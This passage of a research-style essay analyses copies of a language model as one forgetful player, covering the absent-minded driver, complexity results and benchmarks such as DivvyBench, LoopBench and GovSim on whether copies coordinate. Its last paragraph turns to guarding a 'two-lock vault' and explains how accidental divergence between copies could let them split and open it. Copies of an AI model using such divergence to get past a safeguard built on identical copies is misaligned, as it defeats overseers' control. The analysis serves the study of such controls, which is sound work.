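The player c, who acts for each copy in turn and forgets every earlier call, has imperfect recall. Copies with the same context correspond to repeated visits to one information set, a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls this kind of forgetting absentmindedness, in which the player cannot recall whether she has been in the same situation before.

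*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) notes that treating a whole team as one forgetful agent is common. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions a case very close to copies of a language model, in which users deploy the same source code in several contexts and the instances do not all have the same information.

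The best-known example is the absent-minded driver from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A motorway has two exits that look alike, and the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. Two copies with identical contexts face the same problem if each copy decides at a different exit.

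A free coalition gets 4, because one member can drive on and the other can leave. The copies' two deterministic policies, "leave" and "drive on", pay 0 and 1. If each copy drives on with probability p, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The draws must be separate, because a shared random signal that chose between the two deterministic policies would give an expected payoff of at most 1. By contrast, randomness never improves the best expected payoff for a single player with perfect recall.

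Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between planning and acting in this example. Suppose the driver plans to drive on at every exit. When he reaches one, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving has an expected payoff of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. That is twice what he gets by driving on (Futility Closet, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, 2016). Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

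The expected payoff of 2 assumes that the driver changes only the decision at hand. If the change applies at both exits, he leaves at the first and gets 0. For copies, the first case corresponds to changing one copy, and the second to changing the policy they all share.

At p = 2/3, the driver also gains nothing by changing a single decision. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so when he reaches an exit he can assign probability 3/5 to its being the first. Leaving then has an expected payoff of 2/5 · 4 = 8/5. Driving on has an expected payoff of 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4 = 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, so its overall expected payoff is also 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5.

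In any game of this kind, the expected payoff of a shared policy is a polynomial, such as 4p − 3p², in the probabilities that the policy assigns to actions. Tewolde and colleagues also prove the converse, that every polynomial is the expected payoff in some game with one forgetful player. Finding the best randomised policy is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial over lists of probabilities.

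Deciding whether a forgetful player can reach a given payoff is NP-hard even in games with one information set that end within three steps. For copies, this corresponds to a team whose members all have the same context and make at most three decisions between them. Numbering the copies doesn't remove the difficulty in general, since the problem is also NP-hard for some short games without absentmindedness. A single player with perfect recall, by contrast, can find the best strategy in polynomial time. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Gimbert and others that the forgetful player's problem is complete for ∃ℝ, a class between NP and PSPACE that consists of questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. The best probabilities can be irrational, which complicates the problem.

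A very small task shows where the difficulty comes from. Two copies with the same context each name a person from a list, and they succeed if the two people know each other. A free coalition can succeed every time by agreeing on any two acquaintances. For copies that draw names independently, a theorem of Motzkin and Straus gives the best probability of success as

1 − 1/ω

where ω is the size of the largest group whose members all know one another. Finding ω is NP-hard, so computing the copies' best odds is too. If all K people on the list know one another, the formula gives 1 − 1/K, which agrees with the earlier result for two copies that must choose different options.

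Finding a policy that no single copy could improve on is easier than finding the best shared policy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, prove that finding a Nash equilibrium that respects a team's symmetries is CLS-complete, which they describe as exactly as hard as gradient descent problems. In gradient descent, a program repeatedly makes small changes that improve the result. The equilibrium found this way may perform much worse than the best shared policy.

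*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared practical methods on 61 problems with forgetful players. Algorithms based on regret matching, which favour actions that would have done better so far, consistently outperformed projected gradient descent and similar methods, often by orders of magnitude. These algorithms also search for policies that no small change would improve to first order, so a good result on the benchmark does not prove that a policy is the best the team could use.

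### An unknown number of copies

An operator may start as many copies as the workload requires, so a guarantee should hold for any number of them. Sometimes checking one small system is enough to cover all larger ones. For example, a result for one copy holds for any number if all the copies always have the same context and follow a deterministic policy, and if the rules depend on which actions occur but not on how many copies take them. In general, an analyst needs methods from parameterised verification, which studies systems with an arbitrary number of agents.

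Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar (2020), in *Synthesizing safe coalition strategies*, consider a game in which the environment secretly chooses the number of agents, and every agent sees which states the game visits. After every history, a joint plan assigns an action to each agent in an infinite list. The plan wins if it keeps the game in safe states however many agents there are. Bertrand and colleagues prove that deciding whether a winning plan exists is PSPACE-hard and can be done in exponential space.

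Their agents may follow different strategies, so the result does not apply directly to copies. In one example, the first move reveals whether the number of agents is even or odd, and later they must all choose action a if it is even and b if it is odd. Copies can follow this plan because all agents act alike in it. In another example, agent 2 plays b and all the others play a, and the next state reveals whether there is more than one agent. Copies without labels cannot follow this plan because it requires agent 2 to act differently from the others.

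Giving every copy a unique identifier is not a simple solution either. Bertrand and colleagues report that most verification problems for systems of arbitrary size become undecidable when agents have unique identifiers, especially if their programs can use them. Identifiers made the two-copy line decidable because only two were needed, but a team of unlimited size needs an unlimited number of them.

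*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) verifies statements about time and knowledge for any number of agents, but its logic leaves out the temporal operator X because a formula with X can count the agents, which makes the verification problem undecidable. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (2019) also allows the number of agents to change during a run, as it would if someone started and stopped copies to match demand.

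If no shared policy works for three copies, then none works for every number of copies, so checking a single team size can rule out a general solution. Ehlers and Finkbeiner propose using symmetric synthesis for this purpose. Even if each size has a policy that works, there may be no single policy that works for all sizes, because the best policy can depend on the number of copies. For example, when exactly one copy must act, the best policy for ten copies succeeds 24% of the time with three copies, while a policy designed for three succeeds 44% of the time.

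## What copies of language models do in experiments

In experiments, the policies of actual language models often achieve much less than the best possible shared policy could. Copies usually manage to choose the same option if they all read the same list in the same order. They often fail to choose different options, even when they could use a label or their own history to do so. Small changes to a prompt can reverse both results.

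### Choosing the same option

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play about 53,000 single-round games, each model only with copies of itself. They told each copy in its prompt that the others ran the same model, but the copies could not communicate and their random draws were separate. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their companies' servers. The other 11 were open-weight, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

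Each copy reported a probability for every action, and the researchers used these to calculate the expected joint payoff. They scaled it so that the worst possible joint outcome scored −1, the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium scored 0, and the best possible joint outcome scored 1. For example, suppose two players receive 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses its preferred action with probability 0.6 and receives 1.2 on average. This equilibrium scores 0, and both choosing A scores 1.

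The two hosted models beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored nearly as high in games where the players only had to match. Varying the number of actions from two to ten made little difference, and larger open-weight models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

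Matching was harder when the copies had different favourites, as in the example with A and B. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in games of this kind, close to the worst outcome. A pair of copies gets such a score if each picks its own favourite or each picks the other's. In both cases the copies follow the same rule but choose different options.

The researchers rotated the action labels between games so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination. The paper does not say whether both copies in a game saw the same rotation. If they did, they could still match by choosing the first option.

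*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DivvyBench, a test in which two copies of a model have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. In the matching version, they take a target only if both select it in the same step, and in the splitting version, only if exactly one of them does. The copies cannot send messages, but each sees what the other did in earlier steps. Their prompts are the same except for one line that calls one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower".

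Yuan and colleagues compared several sets of instructions, including these:

- plain reasoning, in which a copy considers the scene and takes the most useful action;
- partner prediction, in which it predicts the other copy's next action and chooses the best response;
- role-and-scene reasoning, in which it works out whether the team must share or divide the targets, derives a division of the work, and takes the part that belongs to its role.

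The main model was Qwen3.5-35B, run at a temperature of 0.7 with its longer reasoning mode off. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the two copies took all eight targets, first when both saw the targets in the same order, then when one copy's list was reversed or shuffled.

| Instructions | Task | Same order | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | Matching | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
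| Plain reasoning | Splitting | 40.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| Partner prediction | Matching | 86.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Partner prediction | Splitting | 72.7 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| Role-and-scene reasoning | Matching | 100.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Role-and-scene reasoning | Splitting | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

With plain reasoning, each copy tended to choose the first target on its own list, even though the rules warned that the orders might differ. Like the "first lever" rule in the lever game, this produces a match only when the lists start with the same target. Copies using role-and-scene reasoning did much better because they often ordered the targets in a way that did not depend on the list. With the coloured balls, they sorted the names alphabetically in 61.7% of decisions when one list was reversed and 65.2% when it was shuffled.

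*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of matching. It gave more than 20 models 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list of options, such as five times of the week. The instruction was to pick an option, to guess what someone else would pick, or to coordinate with someone else. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

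The score for a question is the number of options multiplied by the probability that two randomly chosen answers agree. Random answers score about 1, and complete agreement on one of five options scores 5. The table gives average scores for people and for two families of models with no special prompting.

| | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
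| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more often when they were trying to agree than when they were only picking an option. The models agreed almost as often when they were only picking, so most of their agreement seems to come from shared habits and little from reasoning about the other player.

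Each family in the table pools two or three versions of a model, so the answers do not all come from exact copies. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family agreed with each other substantially more than models from a mixture of families did. Even so, a score of 2.50 on a question with five options means two answers agree only half the time. One reason is that the order of the options changed. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models nearly always chose whichever came first. When the prompt asked for the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

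Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve results and sometimes made them worse. At higher effort, the model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Longer reasoning can also produce too many candidates. When a prompt stressed culture and the question offered five years, including 2000, the model at high effort often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league.

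Telling copies that their partner is an identical copy may not be enough for them to settle on a convention. According to Yuan and colleagues, Hayler and colleagues (2026) told agents this, and the agents still did not settle on one.

### Choosing different options

Several open-weight models did very badly in the games where Sinishaw and colleagues required the two copies to choose different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. To see what this means, take a game with two actions that pays each player 1 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. If both copies choose the first action with probability p, they score

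−(1 − 2p)²

A score of −0.5 therefore corresponds to two copies that each put about 85% of their probability on the same action. Two copies choosing by fair coin toss would have scored 0.

Sinishaw and colleagues say these failures happened because the copies had no player number to break the tie. But they also describe querying the two copies "as Players 1 and 2". They do not print the prompts, so it is unclear whether the copies saw these numbers.

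The hosted models' scores suggest that they did. Suppose a game has k actions and pays only for different choices. Copies with identical inputs and separate random draws choose the same action with probability at least 1/k. They score 1 if they certainly differ, −1 if they certainly match, and in between no more than the corresponding average. Their average score is therefore at most

1 − 2/k

This is 0 with two actions and 0.8 with ten, and it averages about 0.57 over the game sizes in the study. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. The calculation is only a guide because the actual payoffs were less regular than in this simple game, but the copies probably had some way to tell themselves apart, and the player numbers are the obvious candidate. If so, the open-weight models failed because they did not use a label that would have let them split, which is not the reason the paper gives.

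DivvyBench separates the effect of a label from the effect of a rule for using it. With a short prompt and a temperature of 0, the copies never finished the splitting task with the coloured balls, whether or not the prompts called them Leader and Follower. All the episodes in a scenario use the same targets in the same arrangement, so the repeated failures are closer to one observation than to many. The result is still what one would expect, because a copy can learn from the word "Leader" which one it is, but not which balls to take.

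The next table shows how often, in percent, the copies finished the splitting task when they had the role-and-scene instructions and the researchers changed the label.

| Label | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

A label isn't much use without a rule, or a rule without a label, as in the example of three copies and three jobs. At temperature 0, the labels "Leader" and "Follower" worked better than "A0" and "A1", perhaps because the words suggest who goes first, although in principle they distinguish two copies no better.

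Across the matching, splitting and mixed versions, role-and-scene reasoning succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% for partner prediction and 64.7% for plain reasoning. The role-and-scene instructions already contain much of the solution, since they tell the copies to put the targets in a standard order and divide them by role. The result therefore shows what an operator can achieve with a common instruction, but not that copies would find such a convention by themselves.

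Partner prediction does worse because a copy's prediction can become wrong when both copies act on it. If each copy expects the other to take the red ball and so takes the blue one, both predictions are wrong. In the splitting task, the copies predicted each other correctly only about 30% of the time after the first step, and seeing more of the other copy's past choices did not help. In the matching task, where plain reasoning already worked well, their predictions were right more than 90% of the time.

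Copies without labels could have done far better than 12.7%. They could pick targets at random until they picked different ones, which happens with probability 7/8 at each step. From then on, for example, the copy whose target came earlier in the list could take the next remaining target at each step, and the other copy could take the one after it. They would need only three more steps, so they would run out of time only if they picked the same target in each of the first seven steps, which has a probability of 1/8⁷, or about one in two million. Yuan and colleagues calculate a limit of 27% for finishing in four steps, but it applies to copies that keep drawing from the same distribution after their histories have diverged.

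With plain reasoning and the usual labels, copies of GPT-OSS-20B finished 92.7% of splitting episodes, more than twice the rate for copies of Qwen3.5-35B. They did worse at matching, with a rate of 83.3% against 96.7% for Qwen3.5-35B.

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tests whether copies can escape from a loop in which they keep making the same mistake. It arranges three, five or eleven copies in a ring, and each copy must choose one of two colours, avoiding those of its neighbours. Because the number of copies is odd, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the best possible result is one clash. If all the copies start with the same colour and switch at once, every pair clashes again.

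Each copy saw its own node number, its neighbours' numbers and the colours so far, and could write private notes for later steps. The copies' contexts therefore differed from the start, and they were sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so the proof that deterministic copies cannot break symmetry does not apply. The experiment tests whether the copies use these differences.

The score compares the average number of clashes during a run with the starting number and the best possible number. A team scores 100% if it has only one clash throughout and 0% if its average is no lower than the starting number. Each score is the average of five 15-step runs.

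| Team | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Program that updates its colour with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 usually escaped the loop, while GPT-4.1 Nano hardly ever did. In one run that Parsaee and colleagues describe, all the copies began by switching colours when they clashed. Some then wrote themselves a note to wait a turn before switching, and the loop broke when those copies kept their colours while the others switched. A simple program with private randomness did better than o3 on every ring, although o3 less often increased the number of clashes.

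In a few further runs on the ring of three, copies of GPT-5.1 found a rule based on their labels, in which the copy with the smallest number switches and the others stay. Copies of the smaller o3-mini consistently failed on this ring until their prompts included the notes from a successful o3 run, after which they escaped in two of three trials. As in DivvyBench, a shared instruction gave the copies a policy they had not found themselves.

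### Larger teams and shared resources

Results were worse when more than two copies had to coordinate. Sinishaw and colleagues also formed two teams of two or three copies each, in games where the payoff depends only on how many members of each team choose each action. With two actions, the highest scores came from games where each team needs a certain number of its members to act. All the open-weight models beat the equilibrium in those games, and DeepSeek-R1 14B scored highest at 0.59. With three actions, the highest score in any kind of game was 0.24, and most models scored below 0 in almost every kind.

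The researchers left the two hosted models out of the team games because of the cost. Those models had been much better than the open-weight ones in some of the two-player games, so the decline shows little about stronger models.

Even matching gets harder as a team grows if the copies are not quite deterministic. If each copy independently chooses the expected target with probability 0.95, two copies both choose it about 90% of the time, but five all choose it about 77% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues increased the team from two copies to five in the matching version of DivvyBench, success fell under every method except role-and-scene reasoning.

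Some failures have nothing to do with sharing a policy. Yuan and colleagues also used GovSim, a game in which five copies take from a common pool of up to 100 units. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to that limit. The copies can keep the pool full indefinitely if each takes 10 units a round, so a single policy is enough, without labels. With plain reasoning, however, the pool lasted only about three of the 12 rounds on average. Many copies had worked out that one person could safely take 50 units from a full pool but had not divided that by five. With role-and-scene reasoning, the pool lasted about ten rounds.

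With 100 copies, a fair share is half a unit, but copies can take only whole units. The game then becomes a splitting task, in which half the copies must take one unit and the other half none.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied agents that repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by fair coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds. They suggest that agents that reason alike make their requests at the same time.

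Mori and Johnson provide only weak evidence about copies. They group models from three companies and do not say that the agents in a run were copies of one model. They also varied the agents' personality prompts and how randomness entered their decisions, so the difference between larger and smaller models may have causes other than size.

The paper's own measurements also suggest that agents with an optimistic personality prompt caused overloads mainly by making requests too often. In the runs with three agents and one unit, these agents overloaded the system 89% of the time, although their choices were almost uncorrelated. Three agents who each independently made a request with probability 0.8 would produce about the same result.

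The payoff rule may have encouraged this. The agents' goal was to earn as many points as possible, and each earned a point for requesting when total requests stayed within capacity or for not requesting when they exceeded it. With three agents and one unit, the shared random policy that earns the most points has each agent request half the time, which overloads the system in half of the rounds.

### How far a single policy describes these systems

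Two copies with the same weights and decoding settings have the same policy by definition. This helps only an analyst who knows what the copies read and how the policy responds when those inputs differ. The response can be very uneven. In DivvyBench, reversing one copy's list changed the outcome of the plain-reasoning runs almost completely, while the labels "Leader" and "Follower" often made little difference.

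Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of the labels by comparing how often each copy chose each target in the first step. Their measure is 0 if the two copies choose each target at the same rate and 1 if neither ever chooses a target that the other chooses. The copies are certain to split only if the value is 1. In the splitting task, the value was 0.31 with plain reasoning and 0.78 with role-and-scene reasoning. In the matching task, it was almost exactly 0 with both. Whether copies with different labels behave differently therefore depends on the task.

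Different models can also behave almost as if they shared a policy, as Qwen3.5-35B and Google's Gemma-4-26B did on the tasks Yuan and colleagues tested. Given plain instructions, the mixed pair finished 53.3% of splitting episodes, compared with 40.7% for two copies of Qwen and 48.7% for two copies of Gemma. The mixed pair still succeeded at matching 98.7% of the time.

Giving the copies different instructions could have a larger effect. When one copy of Qwen used plain reasoning and the other used partner prediction, they finished 97.3% of splitting episodes in one arrangement and 74.0% when they swapped instructions. Two copies that both used partner prediction finished 72.7%, so different instructions helped very little in the second arrangement. An operator who wants agents to act differently from each other may do better to give them different instructions than to buy a second model,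 but has to test the particular combination.

The remaining difficulty is chance. The DivvyBench results were not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0, which should remove chance. The test repeated the same scene 50 times in each of three scenarios. A deterministic pair should have always succeeded or always failed in each scenario, so its overall success rate could only be 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%. Copies labelled "A0" and "A1" succeeded 92.7% of the time.

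Yuan and colleagues do not discuss the cause. One likely explanation is that a server rounds its calculations slightly differently depending on which other requests it is processing, which can change which of two almost equally probable continuations the model picks. Copies without labels also made different choices at times. In the splitting task at temperature 0, they took at least one target in about a fifth of their steps, whereas they would have taken none if they had always chosen alike.

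Someone guarding the two-lock vault therefore should not rely on identical prompts and a temperature of 0 to keep the copies from splitting. An analyst can model the accidental differences that remain as a small amount of private randomness. These differences would seldom help the copies on a single attempt, but copies that can keep trying need only one to open the vault.
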